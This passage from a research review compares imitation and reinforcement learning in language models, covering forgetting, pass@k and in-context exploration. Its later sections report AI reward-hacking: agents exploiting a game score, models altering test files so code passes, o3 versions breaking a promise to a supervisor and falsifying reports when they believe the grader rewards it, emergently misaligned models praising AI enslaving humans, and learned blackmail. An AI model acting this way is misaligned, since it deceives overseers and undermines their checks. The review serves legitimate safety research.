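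The length of training also affects the comparison. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) finds that performance on changed tasks peaks early in supervised fine-tuning and then declines. Reinforcement learning from a later checkpoint recovers some of the loss but generally doesn't exceed the early peak. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that published comparisons differ in how long they trained, whether the examples included long reasoning, and which model they started from.

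The copying loss therefore doesn't by itself make a model memorise. Fine-tuning generalised badly when its examples were too uniform or too few, or when it went on too long. Pretraining text is far more varied than thousands of card games with the same instructions, so these failures are a poor guide to what the same loss does in pretraining.

### Forgetting and closeness to the starting model

The evidence that reinforcement learning better preserves old abilities is more consistent. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They ran each method with many settings so they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed after reinforcement learning but fell substantially after supervised fine-tuning, especially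 when the new task was mathematics. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern when tested on opening and closing drawers.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far the model moves from its starting point. Many policies can solve a new task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two models give to the same answer.

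For example, suppose the model completes "She put the book on the" and receives a reward for any word except "floor". It starts with probabilities of 0.50 for "table", 0.30 for "shelf", 0.15 for "floor" and 0.05 for "piano". The policy closest to the original that always earns the reward drops "floor" and divides the other three probabilities by their sum, 0.85, giving 0.59, 0.35 and 0.06. All three grow by the same factor, so the divergence from the original model is ln(1/0.85), or 0.16 nats. A model that has learned to copy a teacher who always writes "piano" also earns the reward every time, but its divergence is ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats.

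Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, policy-gradient training converges to the closest successful policy, roughly because such training only changes the relative frequency of answers the model already gives. Actual training need not follow the theorem exactly, because a plain reward reinforces common successes more than rare ones, so "table" would become more frequent relative to "piano".

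To test the explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to name any even digit when shown a handwritten even digit, and any odd digit when shown an odd one. The network had already learned to recognise clothing, and they measured how much of this it forgot. The divergence on the new task accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. Measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for at most 58 per cent. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71 per cent.

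They then calculated the set of correct labels closest to what the network already answered, and trained the network to copy labels drawn from it. This network forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. A network trained to copy a reinforced network's outputs forgot roughly as much as the reinforced network had. Copying therefore causes more forgetting than trial and error when the copied answers are far from what the network would have said, but not necessarily otherwise.

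In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. In one version, each model wrote answers before training began and then learned to copy the correct ones. It forgot more this way than with reinforcement learning, for a similar gain on the new task. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model then learned the new task less well.

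Sampling fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data substantially reduced forgetting. The answers therefore need to come from a model close to the current one, but not necessarily from the exact version being updated. Fresh answers probably help because a fixed set becomes outdated during training, and copying it repeatedly makes those answers far more probable than others the model could have given.

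Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which could also explain these findings. Chen and colleagues got similar results when they removed the penalty, except for the Llama models on instruction following. Shenfeld and colleagues did not use a penalty.

Chen and colleagues also simulated the effect with bell curves, one standing for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model was a single curve, it could only learn the new task by moving away from the old knowledge, and copying preserved slightly more of that knowledge than reinforcement learning did. When the model had two curves, reinforcement learning moved one of them to the new task and left the other almost unchanged. Copying reduced the two-curve model's overlap with the old knowledge by 0.12. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is more like the model with two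 curves because it can do many things.

### New solutions or more frequent old ones

Reinforcement learning may not teach a model to solve anything new if it mainly changes how often the model gives answers it could already give. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning, giving them many attempts at each problem in mathematics, programming and questions about images.

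The reinforced models solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt per problem. As attempts increased into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then solved more. With 128 attempts per problem, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems in one mathematics benchmark than its reinforced version. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during reinforcement learning, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

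An example with two problems shows how both can happen. Suppose the original model solves the first problem in 10 per cent of its attempts and the second in 2 per cent, an average of 6 per cent. With 128 attempts, it almost certainly solves the first and has a 92 per cent chance of solving the second. Reinforcement learning then raises the first pass rate to 90 per cent and lowers the second to zero. The average rises to 45 per cent, but the model will solve only one of the two problems even with 128 attempts.

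To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in a collection of school mathematics. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the reinforced model for 23 of 25. The results were similar in programming, where a lucky guess is unlikely to succeed because a program has to pass several tests. Making the reinforced model's sampling more random, so that its answers were as varied as the original model's, removed only part of the difference between the models.

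They also measured the probability that the original model assigned to the reinforced model's solutions. These solutions were about as probable as the more typical of the original model's own, which suggests that it could already have written them. This part of the evidence is thin, since it covers only two problems with 16 solutions each.

A model that copied solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its original version at every number of attempts tested. Here copying, rather than reinforcement, introduced new solutions. But the two methods differed in their source of information as well as their loss. DeepSeek-R1's solutions contained knowledge that the smaller model lacked, and DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Grading the smaller model's own attempts provides none of that knowledge.

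The claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing new also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a language model would eventually produce any solution by chance, since it gives every possible text some probability. If a solution comes up once in a million attempts, 256 attempts will almost certainly miss it. Training that makes it common would count as discovery for practical purposes. This can happen in stages, as in the graph experiments, where practice on smaller graphs made success on larger ones possible.

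Some later methods improve pass@k. MaxRL, which gives more weight to rare successes, raised it above the original model's level in most of the comparisons described earlier, so the narrowing results at least partly from the usual weighting. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses repeated sampling to find problems at the limit of what the model can solve, gives the model help from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The new ways of reasoning came from the teacher, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that copying can add reasoning that the model's own attempts do not contain.

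### How much imitation must come first

Trial and error needs some initial success, but a model may reach that point with less pretraining than the usual order of training suggests. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. They trained copies of each checkpoint on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning, or both in sequence.

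After only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on school mathematics from about 2 to about 18 per cent, and also raised pass@32 substantially. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone had a higher pass@1 than fine-tuning on one written solution per problem, and did about as well as fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The model trained by reinforcement learning alone had not been trained on any worked solutions to these training problems, and its only feedback was whether its final answers were right.

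For some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, training failed entirely with some random seeds, and the reported figures leave out these runs. The pretraining text was also unusually helpful, since about a fifth of it was mathematics. On harder competition problems, reinforcement learning alone did worse than fine-tuning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to pretraining closed this gap. But a model four times as large, trained on the original text, gained no more from reinforcement learning than the small one.

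But when fine-tuning used all of the roughly 23 written solutions available for each problem, it beat reinforcement learning on pass@8 and pass@32. As in Hou and colleagues' experiment, part of the apparent advantage of trial and error came from comparing training on many attempts with training on a single example per problem.

Bansal and colleagues also reply to Yue and colleagues. In their experiments, pass@32 fell slightly only when reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning on the same problems, and it rose when there was no supervised fine-tuning first. They conclude that the loss of variety results from the order of training and is not inherent in reinforcement learning.

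This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments also started from pretrained models without a separate fine-tuning stage. The two sets of experiments differ in other ways. Bansal and colleagues' checkpoints had seen little text and solved few problems, so they had much more room to improve. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, whereas some of Yue and colleagues' original models overtook the reinforced ones only after a hundred or more.

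Other models do need supervised fine-tuning first. When Chu and colleagues tried to teach their Llama model the card game by reinforcement learning alone, every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling replies from which the checking program couldn't extract an answer, so there was nothing to reward. Reinforcement learning also failed when it started from a checkpoint that had been fine-tuned too much, because the model kept applying the rule from training.

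A model's score after fine-tuning is an unreliable guide to its score after later reinforcement learning, so it is hard to tell in advance how much fine-tuning is best. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), longer fine-tuning improved a model's scores only moderately but greatly increased what it gained from reinforcement learning. Continuing until the model had nearly memorised the examples brought little further benefit but did no harm. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews other experiments in which the checkpoint with the best scores after fine-tuning led to a weaker model after reinforcement learning.

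### Separating the attempts from the feedback

Two intermediate methods help separate the effects: fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers, and on-policy distillation, where a teacher model scores every token the model writes. The table arranges the methods by who writes the answers and what feedback the model receives.

| | Guidance on every token | A verdict on the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
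| Someone else's answers | Pretraining; ordinary supervised fine-tuning | SimPO with answers from other models |
| The model's own answers | On-policy distillation | Reinforcement learning; fine-tuning on the model's own successful answers |

SimPO trains a model on pairs of answers by making the good one more probable relative to the bad one. Shenfeld and colleagues used it with correct and incorrect answers from other models. Fine-tuning a model on its own successes uses the ordinary copying loss, but it belongs with reinforcement learning because the model copies only the answers that were judged successful. In on-policy distillation, the teacher can give its probabilities for every possible token, which counts as instruction, or only for the token the student chose, which is strictly a score. In both cases, the student gets information about each token in its answer.

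Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. GRPO and a form of reinforcement learning that ignored failed attempts, which both used the model's own current answers, preserved old abilities well. Ordinary fine-tuning and SimPO, which used outside answers, did not. Whether the model also learned from incorrect answers made little difference, so the reduced forgetting comes from the source of the answers. But the experiment with the closest correct labels shows that outside answers can work just as well if they are close enough to the model's own.

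Speed depends more on the feedback. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen team, 2025) compares reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already been trained to copy answers from larger models. The model initially solved 55.0 per cent of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 per cent in 1,800 GPU-hours. The model wrote its own attempts in both cases, so the difference comes from the teacher's guidance. Lu's experiment for Thinking Machines, described earlier, found a similar reduction in computing time.

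The report also gives the proportion of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts, which stayed at 90.0 per cent after reinforcement learning and rose to 93.3 per cent after on-policy distillation. This pattern agrees with Yue and colleagues' result for copied solutions, but the competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is one problem. Yue and colleagues' comparison and the curriculum method provide better evidence for new solutions. In all these cases the additional ability seems to come from a more capable teacher, which either supplies text for the student to copy or grades the student's own text.

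Generalisation depends less clearly on either ingredient. Using only ordinary supervised fine-tuning, Lin and colleagues improved it by varying the instructions and adding worked reasoning, and Hou and colleagues improved it by adding more solutions. A model that makes its own attempts gets some of this variety automatically, because it samples several answers to each problem, but a developer can also supply it through the data.

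### When checking is easier than answering

Training a language model on its own attempts, scored by a reward model, tends to work better than training it directly on the human judgements used to train the reward model. This remains puzzling because the reward model and the new attempts add no information beyond what was already in the data and the original model.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. For many tasks, a rule for recognising a good answer is simpler than a rule for producing one, so it takes fewer examples to learn. A completed Sudoku is easy to check, because each row, column and box must contain every digit once, but solving one takes much more skill. Once the reward model has learned to check answers, reinforcement learning searches only among policies that do well by that check. Direct training searches among all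 possible policies, including many that fit the same examples but follow no simple standard, so it needs more data.

They tested this on summaries of online posts. Training on the model's own attempts normally gave better results than direct training on the same judgements. The advantage disappeared when the summaries were only two words long, because writing such a summary is hardly more difficult than judging one. It also disappeared when the score measured how closely a summary matched a particular human-written one. To predict that score, the reward model would have to predict what the human had written, which is as difficult as writing the summary.

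Under this explanation, trial and error has an advantage even when it adds no information, but the advantage is unlikely to carry over to ordinary pretraining, where an answer is right only if it matches the recorded token. A program that has the text can check this easily, but a model that had to learn the check for new contexts would need to predict the next token, which is already the pretraining task.

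## Behaviour of trained models: exploration within a conversation and reward-seeking

Training on scores can lead a model to do things nobody demonstrated, because a score doesn't specify how to earn it. A model that learns by prediction reproduces what its training text contains, which may include people or programs learning by trial and error. A trained model's behaviour in a conversation therefore need not resemble the way it learned.

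### Predicting the actions of a learner

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer on records of other programs' learning. They first ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved every observation, action and reward, from the early unsuccessful attempts to the last successful ones. They then trained the transformer to predict each recorded action from the history before it, using the same loss as behavioural cloning.

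In these records, later attempts are better than earlier ones. To predict a later action well, the transformer has to infer how the rewards so far would have changed the learner's behaviour. It can only do this if its context covers more than one attempt. In the experiments, it needed a context of two to four attempts to learn nearly optimally.

One of the tests was a dark room, a grid of 9 by 9 squares. The agent could observe its own position but not the goal's, and received a reward of 1 whenever it reached the goal square. Each attempt lasted 20 steps. Laskin and colleagues froze the transformer's weights, put it in new rooms and let it fill its context with its own actions and their results. It improved from one attempt to the next until it was close to optimal. A harder version, with an invisible key and an invisible door, had 6,561 possible tasks. The transformer had trained on fewer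 than 2,000 of them but did nearly as well as possible on a test set of mostly new ones.

A second transformer, trained only on records of fully trained experts, failed to explore in most tasks. The difference was clearest when both models started with part of a half-trained learner's history in context. The model trained on experts stayed at about that learner's level, while the model trained on learning histories kept improving. Laskin and colleagues also compared their method with RL², which produces the same kind of adaptable model by having it practise during training. The model trained on learning histories matched RL² in the dark rooms and came within 13 per cent of it in a three-dimensional maze.

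The transformer could learn faster than the algorithm it imitated. In one experiment, the records contained only every tenth attempt, so the improvement from one record to the next had taken the original algorithm ten attempts. The transformer learned to improve at that faster pace, although the original algorithm did slightly better in the end.

During training, the transformer made no attempts and only corrected its predictions of recorded actions. In a new room, the finished model had all four features of trial and error: it acted, it could act differently on the next attempt, it received a reward, and its actions determined where it went next. The context served as its memory. Sutton's objection that a language model's weights never change in use therefore doesn't rule out learning within a conversation, if the results of the model's actions appear in the context. But the model loses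 what it has learned once the context is gone.

### Learning to experiment from recorded experiments

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an agent trained by imitation can learn to run its own experiments. In the simplest task, five variables influence one another in ways that change with every episode. An expert sets each variable in turn, observes what happens to the others, then uses the results to maximise one particular variable. The agent learns by copying the expert's actions.

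In the training records, variable D never influenced variable E, even indirectly, but in the test E depended most strongly on D. The agent discovered this through its own experiments and used it to earn close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal ones much more often than they matched those of simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the agent learned to experiment on only those five, even when the combination was new to it.

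This only seems to conflict with the example of the prize and the frog, where the recordings left out what the expert knew. Lampinen and colleagues' expert finds things out through experiments that appear in the record, as do the learners in algorithm distillation. Human text includes both kinds, such as a programmer's account of tracking down a bug, which shows the failed attempts, and an encyclopedia article, which states what its writer already knew.

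Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only on next-token prediction. The model had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object in a group won a reward. It could change one feature of an object and see whether that object then won. Four worked examples in the prompt covered only two of the three features. Chinchilla could still solve the task when the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The test shows that next-token prediction can produce this ability. Because the researchers had selected examples that worked well, it doesn't show that a model will use the ability unprompted. They expect training on a model's own actions to produce more reliable strategies.

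### How well language models explore

Ordinary text rarely contains complete learning histories. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) notes that algorithm distillation may require records from thousands of reinforcement-learning runs, and that a model's ability to learn from its context can fade as training continues. Researchers therefore test directly whether language models explore well, usually with a bandit, a set of options like the five-armed gambling machine.

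Suppose a slot machine has two arms, one that pays out 60 per cent of the time and one that pays out 40 per cent of the time. A greedy learner tries each arm once, then always pulls the one with the better average. There is a 16 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.4) that the better arm fails on its only trial while the worse one pays. The greedy learner then never returns to the better arm, and over 100 pulls it wins about 20 fewer times than it would have with that arm. A standard remedy, the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, gives a bonus to arms that the learner has rarely tried. Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on UCB's records from machines where the good arms nearly always had odd numbers. The transformer did nearly as well as UCB on machines where the good arms nearly always had even numbers.

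Language models without such training tend to be greedy. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models often settled early on a worse arm unless the prompt included an explicit instruction to explore. With that instruction, GPT-4 lost the least reward through its choices, but it still struggled when two arms' chances of reward differed by only 0.2. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

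*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) tests exploitation (choosing well from the results in context) and exploration (suggesting what to try) separately. Models exploited well on small problems but did worse on moderately sized ones, and models trained to reason did better than others of the same size. Language models were much more useful for exploration. When there were too many possible actions to test, they picked a short list for a standard bandit algorithm, which worked far better than a method without a language model. Pretraining helps because it provides knowledge about which actions are plausible.

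The same knowledge can also mislead a model. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested models on arms with meaningful names. Informative names made the models explore less, which improved their results when the names fitted the rewards and severely worsened them when they didn't. Austin and colleagues consider such biases unavoidable in a model trained on which words occur together. It is still reasonable for a model to form expectations from the names, and the harm comes from testing them too little.

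Imitation and reinforcement can both improve exploration. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained some language models on bandit problems by having them copy expert algorithms, and others by reinforcement. Both groups improved, but the reinforced models did better on kinds of bandit problem they had not trained on. Pretraining can thus leave a model able to explore, even if it often doesn't.

### Finding an exploit that no text demonstrates

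OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game by reinforcement. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored higher than human players while crashing into other boats, catching fire and never finishing the race. It would not have learned to do this by imitating recordings of people racing.

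Exploration finds such exploits because a model in training samples many attempts, and evaluative feedback reinforces whatever scores well. Suppose an exploit has a one in 100,000 chance of appearing in an attempt. Over the 5.3 million attempts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it would appear about 53 times even if its probability never rose, and it would soon appear more often because each success makes it more probable. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* stresses that a reward can only evaluate the behaviour that exploration produces, so developers could also influence what a model learns by influencing what it tries.

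In pretraining, a model may find shortcuts, as with the path-finding task, but it cannot change the text or the program that calculates the loss. It can still learn about exploits from the text, because people have written at length about rigged tests and gamed targets. It may therefore start reinforcement learning with a greater than one in 100,000 chance of trying an exploit.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes *reward-hacking*, which means taking unintended actions that earn a high reward, from *reward-seeking*, which means reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it. The boat was reward-hacking but not reward-seeking, since it had no concept of a reward. A model that decides against faking a test result because a grader would notice is reward-seeking without reward-hacking. It behaves as the developers wanted, but might not if it believed that nobody was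 checking.

### How reinforcement spreads traits that nobody rewarded

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the spread of traits during reinforcement learning follows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, for training that keeps answers in proportion to their reward, the equation is

change in how common a trait is = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

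The covariance is positive when answers with the trait receive more reward on average than answers without it. For example, suppose a model mentions the grader in 20 per cent of its answers to programming problems, and 60 per cent of those answers pass, compared with 45 per cent of the rest. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.48, and the covariance is 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.48 = 0.024. The trait's frequency rises by 0.024/0.48, or 5 percentage points. If the pass rates stay the same, each round multiplies the odds of the trait by 0.60/0.45, and after ten rounds it appears in 82 per cent of answers.

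The trait doesn't have to cause the success in this calculation. Longer answers might mention the grader more often, for example, and pass more often for other reasons. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking, and found that their estimates closely matched how traits changed in language models trained with GRPO. Copying, by contrast, matches the frequencies in the data, so if 20 per cent of the examples have the trait, it pushes the model towards 20 per cent and no further.

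In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) proves that a model's written reasoning can drift away from ordinary language without limit when reinforcement learning rewards only a checkable result, but not under supervised fine-tuning. In experiments, the drift appeared when a model learned reasoning tasks that its pretraining had not prepared it for. Koller also proves that developers can't limit the drift without limiting the expected reward. The drift matters for safety because people monitor models partly by reading their reasoning.

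Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a similar framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The aim is to find out which pressures favour harmful traits, so that developers can change those pressures instead of training against each harmful trait.

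Training on varied tasks may favour reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards can help with almost any task, while a habit that helps with only one kind of task is reinforced only on that kind. In the simplified mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training tasks made reward-seeking more likely to become dominant, even if it was very rare at first. This is still a hypothesis about real models. If it holds for them, more varied training, a common remedy for narrow habits, could also encourage reward-seeking.

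### Reward-seeking in successive versions of o3

Reward-seeking is hard to observe directly, because a model that seeks the grader's approval and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that developed the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

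They fine-tuned each version on invented articles, memos and transcripts, using the ordinary next-token loss. In one set of documents, the grader preferred one programming style and users preferred another, and a second set reversed these preferences. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed an AI model acting on it, so the models had no behaviour to copy. If a model's style matches the grader's described preference in both cases, it is following the grader's preference rather than the users'.

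The researchers repeated this with three features of style, such as single or double quotation marks, and added OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law as parties. On average over 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so it's unlikely that they had merely become better at absorbing the documents, which should have affected all the conflicts. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two.

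Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using that tool. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it broke the promise. In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership.

| Version of o3 | Grader supposedly rewards finishing the task | Grader supposedly rewards honesty |
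|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

The late version broke the promise about as often before it had read any documents, so its behaviour changed because it believed the grader wanted honesty. The early version became more honest after reading either set of documents, perhaps because both discussed honesty at length. The gap widened in the same way in a second test, where the model could falsify reports.

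The results come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. The early version had already had some reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show how a model with only pretraining would have behaved. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports repeating the method on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and not finding the effect. Reinforcement can therefore increase reward-seeking but doesn't always do so, and nobody has yet established which differences between the two models explain the different results.

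### After a model learns to cheat

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained by reinforcement on programming tasks. Both had learned to pass by altering the files that contained the tests. On short Python tasks, the belief that the grader preferred a certain style shifted the behaviour of the original gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, by an average of 33 percentage points, and that of the cheating version by 86. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the models had learned something more general than how to alter them.

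The effects can extend beyond programming. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic (2025), who found that models which learned to exploit their scoring also misbehaved in situations unlike those in training. Inoculation prompting is a partial remedy in which developers tell the model during training that the exploit is acceptable. The model still learns to use the exploit, but it misbehaves less in other situations because training no longer rewards behaviour it classifies as forbidden.

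### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

None of this means that a reinforced model must want reward. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward changes an agent but doesn't automatically become the agent's aim. If a robot receives a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens whatever computations led it to the bin, which may concern only rubbish and bins. If the robot has never pressed its own reward button, pressing it has never been reinforced, and a robot that cares about tidiness has no reason to start.

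The policy gradient formula supports Turner's starting point. The reward appears in the update only as a weight on the model's own attempt, and is usually not part of the model's input. Algorithm distillation gives the imitating model more direct access to reward than most reinforcement learning does, because the history in its context includes the rewards.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues more broadly that training favours any motive that leads to reinforced behaviour, and that wanting a high reward for the whole task is just one such motive. Højmark and colleagues' results show that a model can come to track its grader. This doesn't refute Turner, whose claim is about what reinforcement does in general, and Højmark and colleagues cite Turner's essay for the point that a model can earn high rewards without any concept of reward. A language model is more likely to track its grader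 than the racing boat was, because pretraining has already taught it what graders and rewards are. Reinforcement then only has to strengthen reasoning that the model can already produce.

### The risks of learning by imitation

Predicting what a person wrote can take more ability than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), which disputes the idea that a model trained only to imitate people will have roughly human abilities and motives. One of his examples is a list on the internet that gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Whoever wrote "8,633 = 89 × 97" could choose the primes first and multiply them. A model that has read only "8,633 =" must factor the number to predict the rest, which is much harder than multiplying when the numbers are large.

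This argument is about what the loss rewards, and a model may never reach that level. If it can't factor the number, it can still keep its loss fairly low by spreading its probability over plausible primes. The argument also gives no reason to think that better prediction makes a model want to please a grader. But it does undermine the assumption that imitation limits a model to human level.

Supervised fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on tasks very different from its training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate about 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of unrelated questions, sometimes asserting that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for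 a class. As with inoculation prompting, the effect of training depended on the apparent reason for the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

Such spreading can also be beneficial. OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations, and the model improved on dozens of other tests, including some outside the areas used in training. Both imitation and reinforcement can therefore produce broad changes from narrow training, and those changes can be good or bad.

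Imitation can also produce reward-seeking. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to make a version of gpt-oss-120b favour the grader, training it on examples that followed the grader's preferences. When the grader and users supposedly preferred different ways of building lists in Python, the difference in this model's behaviour was 81 percentage points, compared with 29 for the original model and 83 for the one that had learned to cheat by reinforcement. They suspect that their fine-tuning taught a fairly superficial pattern, but on this test its effect was about as large as that of reinforcement.

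The most direct evidence about a commercial model comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. They applied supervised fine-tuning to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, then compared them with the released models, which had also been through the later stages of training. The two groups behaved very similarly on safety tests. In one test, a model had to speed up a program timed by a script it couldn't edit, and the researchers counted how often it cheated. The team warns that this may not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

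Fine-tuning examples often come from another model, the teacher, which can pass on its habits to the student trained on them. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, traced two traits of fine-tuned Gemini models, confusion about dates and a willingness to commit blackmail in a highly contrived test, largely to the teacher that had written the answers. For some small sets of prompts, removing the examples from training did not eliminate these traits, but replacing the teacher's answers with those of a different model did. If a teacher has learned a habit through reinforcement, a student may acquire it by imitation alone.

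None of these studies trained one copy of a pretrained model by imitation and another by reinforcement on comparable data, then measured reward-seeking in both, so they can't establish that imitation is safer overall. They support a narrower claim, that training on fixed text never reinforces an exploit missing from the text and limits how far a model's language can drift from its examples. This advantage shrinks when the examples come from a model that learned by reinforcement. It also applies only to training, because a model that has learned from text how to experiment could still discover an exploit during a conversation.
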